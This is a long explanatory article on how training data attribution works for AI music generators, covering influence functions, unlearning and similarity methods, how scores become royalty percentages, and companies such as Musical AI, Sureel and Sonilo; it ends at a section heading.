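A recording influenced a piece of generated music if a model trained without that recording would have been less likely to produce the piece. Checking this directly would mean retraining the model for every recording, which is too expensive for a large catalogue. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes three cheaper approaches. Training data attribution estimates how the model would have behaved without a recording. Output-based attribution searches the training data for recordings that resemble the finished output. Input-based attribution logs the recordings that someone fed into the generator to make the output.

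### Influence as a difference in loss

The loss is a single number that measures how badly a model predicts a piece of audio, and training reduces it. Roughly speaking, a model with a low loss on a piece of music is likely to generate something like it.

Engineers calculate the loss differently depending on the kind of model. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes most current systems as either diffusion models or token models. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it gradually. To find its loss on a piece of music, an engineer adds noise to the piece, has the model predict the clean version and averages the squared error over many noise levels. A token model treats music as a sequence of short codes and predicts them one after another. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole sequence.

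Engineers can also calculate the loss on audio that the model itself generated, which turns the definition of influence into a subtraction. Let x be the output and z a recording in the training data. Let θ be the parameters of the model trained on everything, and θ₋z the parameters of a model trained on everything except z. With L for the loss, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, define influence as

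influence of z on x = L(x, θ₋z) − L(x, θ)

A positive result means the model predicts the output less well without the recording, so training on the recording made the output more likely. A result of zero means leaving the recording out made no difference, and a negative result means training on it made the output less likely.

Suppose a token model has a loss of 500.0 on a soundtrack, and the same model trained without one guitarist's recording has a loss of 500.1, so the recording's influence is 0.1. Because the loss is a logarithm, the second model is e^−0.1, or about 0.9, times as likely to generate that exact soundtrack. A diffusion model's loss tracks probability less directly, so an influence of 0.1 has no such simple meaning. With either kind of model, the recording can influence a soundtrack that sounds nothing like the guitarist.

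### Why retraining for every recording is unaffordable

Choi and colleagues at Sony AI trained their music generator on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of audio. To measure each track's influence by removing it and retraining, they would have had to train 115,000 more models. At a hypothetical one day per model, this would take 315 years on the same machines. They could reuse those models for every output, but would have to train them all again for each new version of the generator. Sonilo, for example, announced V1.1 less than two months after it opened to the public.

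The results would also be noisy. Training uses random starting values for the parameters and a random order for the clips, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. The measured effect of removing one item can therefore vary from run to run, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. If two runs on the same data differ by 0.02 on some output, an influence of 0.001 cannot be detected without repeating the experiment many times.

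Researchers use retraining mainly to check other methods. They remove a group of recordings that a method ranked as highly influential, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained without a random group of the same size. If the method works, removing the high-ranked group should damage the output more. A few dozen training runs on a small model can be enough for this check, but they don't produce a score for each recording in a commercial catalogue.

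### When no single recording matters

The definition gives odd results when recordings are interchangeable. If a stock library has 500 similar cheerful ukulele tracks, a model trained on 499 of them would generate nearly the same ukulele music as a model trained on all 500, so each track's influence is close to zero. But a model trained without any of the 500 may not be able to produce that style at all.

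Something like this seems to happen in large image generators. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford found that the more images a model trains on, the less any one of them matters to a given output, which they call "attribution decay". To test this without constant retraining, they built each generator from many smaller parts, each trained on a different slice of the data. They then switched off the parts trained on a certain image to find out what the generator would have produced without it.

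They trained 24 of these generators, on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. The largest change from removing any one item shrank steadily as the datasets grew. In large datasets, they could often remove every image by a particular artist and get the same output. To check that switching off parts wasn't causing this, they also trained 1,282 separate small models, and the change shrank there too.

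Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) give an example of the same redundancy in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*. They removed a random 40% of the images from a dataset and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Starting from the same random noise, the new model generated pictures very similar to the original model's.

Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to a piece of data if removing that data doesn't change the output. That seems right for one ukulele track, but the 500 tracks together may still have contributed. Anyone measuring influence therefore has to decide whether to remove single tracks, everything by one artist or a supplier's whole catalogue, because the results can be very different. Both studies used images, and a music catalogue with a few distinctive performers may be less redundant.

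Dai and Gifford's design also gives exact answers, at least about the model they built, while other methods only estimate. But engineers have to choose it before training starts, so Sonilo couldn't add it to a finished model. Dai says such generators do very poorly when they have little data.

### Influence functions

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to work out how far a single observation moves an estimate, without calculating the estimate again. Applied to a music model, they predict how the loss on an output would change if one recording were missing:

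change in L(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of recordings in the training data.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on recording z, a list with one number for each parameter.
- ∇L(x) is the same kind of list for the output. The small T turns it on its side so that it can multiply another list, entry by entry, with the products added up.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvature of the average training loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

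Each recording pulls the model's parameters in its own direction during training, and the formula follows from the fact that these pulls cancel out once the model is fully trained. Removing z removes its pull, ∇L(z)/n, so the parameters shift until the remaining pulls cancel out again. Multiplying the missing pull by H⁻¹ gives the size and direction of that shift. Where the curvature is high, the other recordings' pulls change quickly as a parameter moves, so a small shift is enough to restore the balance. Multiplying the shift by ∇L(x) then gives how much it would raise or lower the loss on the output.

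Suppose a model has only two parameters and was trained on 1,000 recordings. The gradient for recording z is (3, −1), and the curvature is 2 for the first parameter and 4 for the second, with no interaction between them. Dividing each entry of the gradient by its curvature gives (1.5, −0.25). If the gradient for the output is (2, 1), the sum of the products is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.25) = 2.75. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00275, the predicted rise in the loss if z had been missing. A recording with the opposite gradient, (−3, 1), would score −0.00275.

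Real models have far more parameters. With a billion, the Hessian would have a billion times a billion entries, too many for any computer to store. Researchers therefore shrink the gradients by random projection, which compresses a long list of numbers into a short one, or replace the Hessian with something simpler. The formula also assumes that training continued until the pulls fully cancelled out, but engineers often stop earlier.

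Choi and colleagues believe that *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Zhang and Ma, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to generated music. Its model was trained on about 200 hours of virtuoso piano playing, a far narrower collection than a commercial generator's.

Another difficulty comes from the size of the gradients. An unusual recording, or one the model never learned to predict well, can have a very large gradient. Its scores are then large for almost any output, so the same few recordings can rank highest whether the customer asked for a lullaby or techno. Some researchers reduce this effect by comparing only the directions of the gradients.

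Han, Liu and colleagues instead put the scores for all outputs on a common scale, then split each score into three parts. The global part is the recording's average score over every output. The group part is what the recording adds, on average, for a cluster of outputs with similar score patterns. The specific part is what remains for the individual output.

Suppose a recording scores 3.0 and 3.2 for two generated ballads, and 2.0 and 1.8 for two techno tracks. Its global part is 2.5, the average of the four scores. Its average for the ballads is 0.6 higher, which leaves a specific part of only 0.1 for the second ballad. The score of 3.2 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the recording shaped that ballad, because most of the score would have been there whatever the model had generated.

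The researchers tested two music generators, each in two sizes, with six attribution methods and three variants. In every case, the scores contained a global part and a group part. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) provides diagnostics that can flag a method for returning nearly the same tracks for every output.

### Unlearning the output

Choi and colleagues use machine unlearning, which approximately removes a recording's effect from a finished model without retraining it. Unlearning each training track in turn, to see whether the model got worse at predicting the output, would require unlearning 115,000 times.

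They do it the other way round. They have the model unlearn the generated output, once, and then check which training tracks it has become worse at predicting. The assumption is that music the model drew on for the output will suffer along with it. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, had already used this approach for images. If θ₋x stands for the parameters after unlearning the output, the score for a track is

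score of z = L(z, θ₋x) − L(z, θ)

The researchers remove x and measure the loss on z, rather than removing z and measuring the loss on x as in the original definition.

Unlearning needs some restraint. An engineer can raise the loss on a soundtrack simply by wrecking the model, and then the loss on every training track would rise too. So Choi and colleagues look for new parameters, θ′, that make the following quantity as small as possible:

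−L(x, θ′) + (n/2)(θ′ − θ)ᵀ F (θ′ − θ)

The first term gets smaller as the model gets worse at predicting the output. The second is a penalty for moving the parameters, and F, the Fisher information matrix, sets how heavy the penalty is for each one. The researchers estimate it by averaging the squared gradients over the training data, so parameters that matter a lot for the rest of the catalogue are expensive to move. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero gives

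θ′ = θ + (1/n) F⁻¹ ∇L(x)

This is closely related to the influence function. If the shift is small, it changes the loss on z by about (1/n)∇L(z)ᵀF⁻¹∇L(x), which is the earlier formula with F in place of H and the two gradients in the opposite order. The order doesn't affect the product, so the swap is reasonable as long as the approximations hold. The swap also saves a lot of computation. Estimating F takes gradients for the training data, but the researchers can reuse F because it doesn't depend on the output. Each new output needs only its own gradient and the loss on every training track.

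Even so, one unlearning step took about 20 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Calculating the losses for the whole training set then took about five hours on eight of them, or 40 processor-hours. At that rate, a service that generated 1,000 soundtracks a day would need almost 1,700 processors running continuously to trace them. It might have to analyse only a sample of its outputs, or find a method that needs less computation.

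The researchers first tested whether the method could find a known answer. They picked 40 varied tracks from the training data, had the model unlearn each one and checked whether that track got the highest score. In their first attempts, the right track ranked about 6,616th on average because the model was largely unlearning silence. The model works with clips of about two minutes, and the software pads shorter tracks with silence. When the researchers left the silence out of the unlearning step, the right track's average rank was 1.0.

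They also looked at which other tracks the unlearning affected. With the best settings, the 100 tracks with the highest scores were much more similar to the unlearned track than the 100 with the lowest (0.66 versus 0.26, where 1 is the maximum). The overall quality of the model's music hardly changed, so unlearning had not simply damaged the model as a whole.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. Unlearning a training track is like tracing an output that copied a recording exactly, and ordinary audio matching can find exact copies. A typical soundtrack blends many influences, and nobody knows in advance which recordings shaped it most. Choi and colleagues did not retrain their model without the top-ranked tracks to see whether the output became less likely.

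In a second experiment, they generated 16 two-minute pieces from different text prompts and scored every track in the catalogue for each piece. A small number of tracks scored much higher than the rest. The scores agreed only partly with those of other methods. Their correlation was 0.56 with a method that compares the generator's internal signals, 0.46 and 0.32 with two methods that compare the audio using separate software, and only 0.11 with a method that splits the model's prediction into a weighted sum over training tracks. (A correlation of 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.) A musician's score could therefore depend heavily on which method a company picked.

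Sony AI's *Protecting Creator's Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) suggests that unlearning could help music platforms reveal which human works influenced a piece of AI-generated music. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) called the research exciting but "a long way from being a product".

Serrà and colleagues, also at Sony AI, have since revised the method. They acknowledge that a drop in the model's performance on a training item does not prove that the item caused the output, although earlier experiments found that the two are correlated. They keep training the model on the original data while it unlearns the output, and stop the unlearning once the model predicts the output almost as badly as an untrained model. They also add exactly the same noise before and after unlearning, so that chance differences in the noise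 don't hide the small change they are looking for.

They also score influence differently, dividing the change in loss by the sum of the losses before and after. If the loss on one item rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its score is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. If another rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its score is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. Simple subtraction would have scored both at 0.1, even though the first loss doubled. They tested this version on images, and settings don't always carry over to music. For instance, Wang and colleagues did best by unlearning only part of their image model, whereas Choi and colleagues got better results by adjusting all of the main layers.

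All these methods require access to the model's parameters and the training recordings. Sonilo could run them itself or give another company access, but a musician who suspected that a soundtrack drew on her work could not run them without that access.

### Searching for similar recordings

Output-based attribution does not need the model. Software called an encoder turns each stretch of audio into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that describes how it sounds. Developers train the encoder to give similar audio similar lists. A search tool then compares the output's embedding with the embeddings of everything in the training data to find the closest recordings.

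A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with (3, 4) for the output, (4, 3) for one track and (4, −3) for another. All three vectors have length 5. The output's similarity to the first track is 24/25, or 0.96, and its similarity to the second is 0.

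Two pieces may share only a short passage, so researchers usually compare segments. For one of their comparisons, Choi and colleagues cut the audio into ten-second segments, starting a new one every second, and kept the highest similarity between any segment of the output and any segment of the track. A two-minute piece has 111 such segments, so comparing two pieces of that length takes 12,321 calculations. These are quick, and researchers need to compute the catalogue's embeddings only once.

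In *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024), Barnett, Pardo and Flores García searched about 5 million clips used to train VampNet, a music generator. They compared two encoders and checked the results with a listening study. According to Kim and colleagues, the similarity rankings largely agreed with what people heard.

The choice of encoder determines what counts as similar. CLEWS, an encoder from Sony AI, learns to recognise different versions of the same piece, even if the performances sound different. It should place Johnny Cash's "Hurt" close to the Nine Inch Nails original, which would help a songwriter looking for uses of her melody. An encoder that mainly captures timbre, the character of a sound, might separate the two records but place Cash's near recordings by other singers with worn voices. A company that searches with only one encoder could miss a match in either the composition or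 the recording.

AI-tribution is the best example of a search tool for ordinary users. Barnett and colleagues tried it out on 26 musicians, media makers and listeners. It shows the most similar training songs, along with material about the music and the artists. The researchers wanted each participant to encounter an output unlike the training data, as well as staged copies and near-copies.

The participants were overwhelmingly positive about the tool, though the groups differed in how they would use it. The researchers say it encouraged participants to engage more deeply with the influences on their music. The study is good evidence that people want to know which songs their music resembles, but it doesn't show whether the songs displayed influenced the output, because the researchers did not retrain the model without them.

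Resemblance can be a misleading measure of influence. A generated twelve-bar blues will resemble thousands of blues recordings because they share a chord pattern that did not originate in any one of them. A similarity search will still rank one of them first, as it would even if nothing in the training data were very close. A recording can also influence music that it doesn't resemble. For example, a model may have learned from it how a drum sounds in a large room and used this in an orchestral cue that a listener would never connect with the recording.

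Earlier research that Han, Liu and colleagues discuss found that, in music generation, similarity and influence matched poorly on average, although they tended to match for the most influential items. Some similar recordings had a negative influence. This could happen if a generated tune and a training track open with the same phrase but continue differently. Training on that track may have made the model more likely to produce the track's continuation, and so less likely to produce the generated tune.

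If an output reproduces thirty seconds of a distinctive recording in the training data, coincidence is a poor explanation, and an investigator can be fairly confident about the source without retraining the model. Output-based attribution is useful for finding such copies, and an outsider needs only the output and a catalogue to search. It gives much weaker evidence about the many recordings that an output merely resembles.

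### Logging what went into each generation

Input-based attribution avoids guessing by controlling what goes into the generator. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at the Seoul company Neutune, built a system called MixAudio that takes no text prompts. The user chooses a short reference recording for each stem (a separate part such as the bass or drums). To add parts to an existing track, the user also supplies a mix of that track. MixAudio logs which recordings it used for each stem and which mix it used for each section.

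The log also separates copyright in recordings from copyright in compositions. The researchers link the reference recording to recording rights because it guides the new part's timbre and playing style, and the mix to composition rights because it guides the harmony and tempo. If a producer used one drummer's recording as the reference and a folk song as the mix, the log would list the drummer's label for the recording rights and the folk song's publisher for the composition rights. Kim and colleagues say that this division reflects how the model behaves, not what copyright law requires.

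A log entry shows that someone supplied a recording, but not that the recording changed the result. A music generator may produce much the same bass line whatever reference it receives. Testing for influence requires replacing one input, keeping the others fixed and seeing what changes, as Kim and colleagues did for MixAudio.

The bigger gap is that the log omits what the model learned in training. MixAudio had to train on many other bass parts before it could turn a reference recording into a new one. Suppose a session player made 300 of the recordings in the training data. If no user ever chooses one as a reference, her name will never appear in the log, even though the model uses what it learned from her recordings every day. The model might also reproduce one of her recordings even if no user supplied it. Kim and colleagues therefore also search the training data for copies, using their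 own encoder.

They define attribution as identifying the recordings a user supplied and verifying that those recordings shaped the output, which is narrower than the counterfactual definition. They suggest that a company could disclose what it trained on and treat payment for training as a separate question.

This approach would not work for Sonilo's present service unless people used it differently. A Sonilo customer normally supplies footage and perhaps a few words of direction, so a log of inputs would usually list no recordings. Sonilo could have its software choose reference recordings from a licensed catalogue before generating the music, and log those. But it would still need training data attribution to estimate the influence of the recordings used to train the model.

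### How scores become percentages

Raw attribution scores mean little to most people, so a company may report percentages instead, as SOCAN Magazine says Musical AI does. The usual method is to divide each recording's score by the total for all the recordings listed. For example, raw scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 add up to 0.10, so the three recordings get 60%, 30% and 10%.

Those figures appear to account for the whole soundtrack, but they add up to 100% only because of the division. Suppose that 20,000 other recordings in the catalogue each scored 0.0001, too little to make the list. Together they scored 2.0, which is 20 times as much as the three listed recordings combined. Here is the same soundtrack calculated both ways:

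| Recording | Raw score | Share of the three listed | Share of the whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 60% | 2.9% |
| Second | 0.03 | 30% | 1.4% |
| Third | 0.01 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 unlisted recordings | 2.00 | left out | 95.2% |

The report leaves out any recording outside the catalogue. If Sonilo had trained on a track that would have scored 0.30, but the attribution company had no copy of it to analyse, the report would still list 60%, 30% and 10%. The percentages also don't show how strong the evidence was. Scores of 0.0006, 0.0003 and 0.0001 would produce the same report, although they might be no larger than the random variation between two training runs.

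Negative scores can produce negative shares. If a fourth recording scored −0.04, the total would fall to 0.06, and the shares would be 100%, 50%, 17% and −67%. A negative share would make no sense in a royalty report, so a company would probably count negative scores as zero or leave those recordings out. Either choice makes the catalogue's total influence appear larger.

Softmax, which Choi and colleagues used in one of their charts, is another way to make scores add up to 100%. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. For scores of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, it gives 34.2%, 33.2% and 32.6%. The first recording's share falls from 60% to 34.2%, although its measured influence is the same.

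A report could avoid much of this confusion by giving the raw scores, the formula and the number of recordings analysed. It could also include a line for everything it didn't list, which would be 95.2% in the example.

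## What does Musical AI's system do, as far as is known?

Musical AI's software analyses generated audio and reports which licensed works influenced it, with a percentage for each source. It assesses recordings and compositions separately. The company doesn't appear to have publicly explained how it calculates the percentages, or whether the software needs access to the model that generated the audio. It probably has at least one tool that works from finished audio alone. Such a tool would suit the models Sonilo has already released but give weaker evidence of influence.

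### From Somms.ai to Musical AI

Sean Power, Matt Adell and Nicolas Gonzalez, three musicians with experience in technology, started Musical AI in late 2023, according to BetaKit's *Musical AI partners with India's Beatoven.ai*. Power is the chief executive. Adell, the chief operating officer, used to run Beatport, an online shop for dance music.

Under its first name, Somms.ai, Musical AI offered a different service, which let labels, distributors and artists train their own music generators on its system and find out which recordings had contributed to each output. Power promised this to "customers who train custom music models in our system", according to Radio Facts' *Somms.ai Unveils AI Music Attribution Model for Artists*. Symphonic helped refine the prototype more than two years before it licensed recordings to Sonilo.

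Adell said at the time that every piece of music carries "Creative DNA", a signature that leads back to its creator. Tracing is harder than this comparison suggests, because a model blends the effects of all its training recordings.

Music Connection's *Musical A.I. is Ushering in a Secure and Fair Future* reported that the company launched its present platform in June 2024 as a "secure go-between" for rights holders and AI companies. The change may have affected how much the company can measure, because a go-between has only what the developer chooses to share, while a company that hosts the training can record every step of it.

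Build Ventures, a Canadian investment firm, led an early funding round of $1.5 million. Adell said then that Musical AI was "the first to master" attribution, according to Houghton's *Musical AI raises $1.5M for rights management*. The investment firm Heavybit led the $4.5 million round in January 2026. Musical AI planned to spend some of that money refining its attribution technology and to move into other creative fields after music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musical AI raises $4.5m to scale AI attribution tech*.

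### From consent to a usage report

Rights holders first put their catalogues on the platform and decide how AI companies may use them. They can monitor and limit the use of their works and request takedowns, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musical.AI teams up with China's Kanjian to deliver licensed music*. A takedown can keep a recording out of future training but doesn't change models already trained on it.

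A developer licenses works from Musical AI's platform and trains a model on them. When the model generates a track, Musical AI analyses it and reports its sources and the percentage attributed to each. The developer can use these reports to monitor usage and pay rights holders continually, according to GamesBeat's *Musical AI raises $4.5M for rights management for generative AI*.

Rights holders can see which training datasets include their works, but it is less clear whether they can see the report on each output. A guitarist might receive the full list of sources for a soundtrack, only her own share of 3 percent, or just a payment. If her distributor holds the account, the distributor may see the figures instead of her. Musical AI's announcements don't mention sending reports to the people who use the music, so a film-maker who wanted to credit the guitarist might never learn her name.

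The Canadian songwriters' society SOCAN (2026) says that Musical AI assesses recordings and compositions separately. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) compares the result to a split sheet, which records each co-writer's share of a song. Unlike the shares on a split sheet, which the co-writers agree on, Musical AI's percentages are estimates made without the musicians' involvement.

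Separating the two rights is hard because training data attribution normally gives one score to each audio file. Musical AI could add up the scores of every recording of the same song. If Johnny Cash's "Hurt" scored 0.02 and the Nine Inch Nails version scored 0.01, the composition would get 0.03 and each recording would keep its own score. But Trent Reznor's composition would then get credit even if the output had taken only the sound of Cash's guitar. Musical AI could instead search the catalogue twice, once with an encoder that responds to melody and harmony and once with an encoder that responds to timbre. SOCAN doesn't explain in its announcement which approach Musical AI takes, or whether the percentages for recordings and compositions add up to 100 when combined or each add up to 100 separately.

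### The Beatoven.ai generator

Musical AI's work with Beatoven.ai is the closest precedent for the Sonilo partnership. Beatoven.ai, based in Bengaluru, sells generated background music for videos, podcasts and games. In December 2024 the two companies announced a generator that they would train on more than 3 million songs, loops, samples and sounds. Musical AI would license the data, attribute the outputs and pay the rights holders, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musical AI and Beatoven.ai to jointly launch*. Payment would depend on usage, and BetaKit reported that the company compared this to streaming.

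The generator came out in late August 2025 as Maestro. Beatoven.ai trained it on material from six suppliers, including Symphonic and the library Pro Sound Effects, and it made only instrumental music at first, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Beatoven.ai launches 'fully licensed' music AI model*. Under the original plan, Musical AI would offer the generator to business clients, who could put their own brands on it. Beatoven.ai also sold Maestro directly, for $20 a month.

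Beatoven.ai promised contributors 30% of the revenue linked to their samples, with Musical AI's system identifying the contributors, according to SiliconIndia's *Beatoven AI Debuts Maestro for Text to Music with Artist Payouts*. Power promised "ongoing payouts every time a work contributes to an output". Broadcast reported that Beatoven.ai has since made a similar promise for a sound effects version that generates clips of up to 35 seconds. If Musical AI traces those clips too, it could presumably trace Sonilo's sound effects.

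Neither company appears to have published how much it has paid, how many people received money or what a royalty report looks like. Maestro shows that Musical AI can get its system used in a commercial generator. No public evidence yet shows that the system has earned any musician a meaningful sum.

SoundBreak, an AI music company co-founded by Kevin Griffin of the band Better Than Ezra, has also used Musical AI to train its models on licensed works with attribution. It hasn't published payment figures either, as far as is known.

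### The catalogue deals

Musical AI also needs recordings to offer developers. In November 2024 it added the catalogue of Kanjian, a Shanghai company that manages music rights and says it has served more than a million creators. Musical AI advertised the catalogue as "fully cleared for AI applications", unlike others that might need a further opt-in. Kanjian's musicians may have already agreed to AI training, but the announcement did not describe what they had signed. Musical AI and SOCAN have since endorsed the stricter-sounding rule that all AI use should be opt-in.

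SourceAudio, a larger partner, is the marketplace that shows rights holders the terms of each deal before they opt in. It lists more than 14 million cleared tracks, nearly 4 million of them with vocals, and 3 million sound effects. Its clients can add their tracks to joint datasets with Musical AI. According to the two companies, developers can train on the data and, "if desired", trace their models' outputs.

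Those two words leave the choice with the developer. A composer could opt in, have her music used to train a commercial model and still receive no attribution, unless her licence required it.

Shutterstock isn't among the catalogue partners Musical AI named when it raised money in January, so Musical AI would need Sonilo or Shutterstock to give it access to the Shutterstock tracks used in training. If Sonilo isn't licensed to share copies with other companies, Musical AI might have to run its software on Sonilo's computers.

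### The SOCAN pilot

In July 2026 SOCAN, which has more than 200,000 members, named Musical AI an "approved technology partner" for attribution. SOCAN Magazine calls the relationship "exploratory" and says one aim is to find out whether the technology is accurate and reliable enough to support payments, so the approval is not an endorsement of the software's accuracy. Hypebot notes that the agreement does not create a royalty system.

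For the first pilot, SOCAN and Musical AI will choose publicly available AI-generated outputs and run them through Musical AI's existing software. SOCAN says it will use members' data only with their explicit permission. Musical AI must keep any non-public information confidential and delete it after the tests.

This restriction protects members but also limits what the pilot can find. If Musical AI has no copy of a member's work, the software can't identify it and might instead assign a high percentage to a similar song from a licensed catalogue.

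### Does Musical AI need access to the model?

Musical AI's descriptions of its system suggest that it performs training data attribution. The company says its technology can determine "what materials in the training dataset influenced generative AI outputs", according to Global News' *The scramble is on to help unscramble the mess*. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* groups Musical AI with Sureel and Soundverse, which promise to track influence at the model level. It contrasts them with companies such as LANDR and Lemonaide, which divide money by how much each person contributed to the dataset.

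At a SOCAN information session in October 2024, Musical AI demonstrated software that ranked the most influential songs by percentage. SOCAN Magazine explained the process using the term "latent space", which here means the numerical form in which a model represents music. The term could refer to the generator's internal signals, which can be read only with access to the model, or to the embeddings used in an ordinary similarity search.

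The SOCAN pilot is better evidence that Musical AI can work without access to the model. Anyone can download a song made with Suno, but Suno doesn't publish its parameters. If the pilot includes songs from Suno or another developer that isn't cooperating, Musical AI's existing software must be able to analyse audio alone. The evidence isn't conclusive because SOCAN hasn't named the generators, and the companies could choose songs from Maestro, whose developer already works with Musical AI.

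Cost also suggests that Musical AI uses a cheaper method than the unlearning that Choi and colleagues tested, which took about 40 processor-hours per output. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, tracing one track that way would cost $80, four times Maestro's monthly subscription. Beatoven.ai's users had generated more than 15 million tracks with its earlier models. If Musical AI does analyse every output of a popular generator, it must use a much faster method. A similarity search would be fast enough, and a method that uses the generator's internal signals as it works might be too.

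Musical AI may well use more than one method. According to Complete Music Update (2026), Sony AI's researchers have described a system that does, examining the model when its developer cooperates and otherwise comparing the output with existing music. There is no sign that Musical AI relies on input-based attribution, which logs the recordings a user supplies.

### What the answer would mean for Sonilo

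If Musical AI compares finished audio with a catalogue, it could start work on Sonilo's soundtracks immediately. It could also trace old ones if Sonilo or its customers had kept copies. Sonilo wouldn't have to share its parameters, which are probably its most valuable asset. But the percentages would measure how closely a soundtrack resembles each recording, rather than how much each recording influenced it.

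If Musical AI examines a finished model, its scores could come closer to measuring influence. Sonilo would have to give Musical AI access to the model's parameters and training recordings, and keep a copy of every version it had sold. A soundtrack made with v1.0 would have to be traced using v1.0, because v1.1 may have been trained on different music.

If the method has to run during training, Musical AI could trace music only from models that Sonilo trains using that method, perhaps including one trained on Symphonic's recordings. Composers in Shutterstock's catalogue, whose music trained v1.0, would get no scores for the soundtracks v1.0 had already produced.

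Sonilo and Musical AI could clear this up without revealing trade secrets by saying which models the partnership covers and whether the software uses the models' parameters.

### How Sureel works

Sureel, Musical AI's best-known rival, has disclosed more about how its system works. In its integrated method, the software tracks how each artist affects the model during training. When a user later enters a prompt, the software analyses how the model processes it and combines that analysis with the information from training. Sureel called this its most precise option on an older version of its website that dealt with images.

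The training stage produces "static attribution vectors", according to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*. These lists of numbers help to calculate the percentage later. "Static" suggests that they stay the same from one output to the next. If the training stage credited a folk singer with 2 percent of a model's overall learning, then without the prompt stage she might get 2 percent of every techno track the model made. This fixed share resembles the global part of an influence score, which Han, Liu and colleagues separate from the part specific to one output.

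Because the integrated method has to run during training, it can't help musicians whose work trained Suno's or Udio's earlier models. The Swedish music rights society STIM requires developers that use its licence to build Sureel's technology into their training.

Sureel has other methods, though. Its older website also described an option that needed only the training images, the prompt and the finished picture. The company's patents also cover more than one method. *Model-based attribution for content generated by an artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aykut and Kuhn, 2024) describes a training process that selects one content creator at a time from those whose work is in the data. Tamay Aykut, Sureel's founder, received another patent with Kuhn in May 2025, for output-based attribution, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Tamay Aykut*. A patent can help explain a method, but patent examiners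 don't test whether its percentages are accurate.

### Warner's purchase of Sureel

On June 10, 2026, Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Warner said the technology gives each work an "AI DNA" by breaking it into parts and tracing how models use them. According to Music Week's *Warner Music Group to acquire Sureel AI*, Sureel will remain a standalone platform, and its registry already holds millions of music assets. Houghton (2026) reported in *Music Tech News* that it will serve both independent and major labels.

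The sale still creates a conflict of interest. Suppose Suno divided a fixed sum among its licensors according to Sureel's scores. Every extra dollar for a Warner recording would come out of another label's share, and Warner would own the company that produced the scores. Even if Sureel were fair, an independent label would have good reason to want an outside check.

Symphonic seems willing to accept the arrangement. In July it agreed to let its artists opt in to Sureel's licensed datasets, with payments "tied to measurable contribution", according to Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution. Symphonic now works with both attribution companies, so one of its artists could get a score from Musical AI for a Sonilo soundtrack and a score from Sureel for another developer's song. The artist couldn't safely compare the two scores, because the companies may use different methods.

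### Sound Patrol and enforcement

Sound Patrol builds tools to help artists and media companies enforce their rights. It is developing ways to detect AI-generated material, analyse possible infringement and attribute outputs, according to *Rights Management Capabilities and Enforcement for AI Music* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

A rights holder who suspects infringement usually can't expect the developer to hand over its model before a lawsuit, so Sound Patrol's tools would probably have to work from the audio. A lawyer using them needs strong evidence about one song and can ignore the thousands of faint influences on it. A royalty system that ignored those influences might leave most of its musicians unpaid.

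### Who pays, and who can check the scores?

Neither Sonilo nor Musical AI has disclosed what Sonilo pays for attribution. Water & Music notes that attribution companies do deals with both rights holders and developers, so each side may worry that the other is the more important customer.

The payment formula determines how serious the worry is. If Sonilo owed more money when the total influence score rose, it would benefit from an attribution company that reported low scores. If it set aside a fixed share of revenue, it would have no financial reason to care which musicians received it. Musical AI might still have a reason to care, since it would make more money when catalogues on its own platform scored well if it earned a commission on payments to them. It hasn't said that it charges this way, but musicians would need to know whether it does.

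In the Beatoven.ai deal, Musical AI agreed to license the recordings, score them and distribute the money. This is convenient for a small developer, but a musician who disputed her share would be complaining to the company that calculated it.

BDC, Canada's state-owned development bank and an investor in Musical AI, describes the company's product as "auditable attribution" in *Musical AI*. The short description doesn't explain who may carry out an audit. An auditor would need the exact version of the model (if the method uses it), the list of recordings analysed, the output, and the attribution software with its settings. Running the calculation again and getting the same percentages would show that Musical AI had reported its results honestly, but not whether the percentages measured influence.

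Musicians often have a contractual right to inspect a record label's accounts. A licence for AI training could include a similar right to inspect attribution scores. It could let an expert examine them confidentially, to protect Sonilo's and Musical AI's software. Symphonic's artists don't license their music to Sonilo directly, so they would probably need Symphonic to negotiate that right and use it for them.

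## How accurate are these methods when tested?

Attribution methods can often find a near copy of a training recording. They have more trouble finding the artist whose style a model has learned, and they usually miss the recordings behind a genre. The main tests of 2026 don't show that any method can give each recording the right percentage. No public test appears to cover Musical AI's software or Sonilo's models.

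### Why nobody has the right answers

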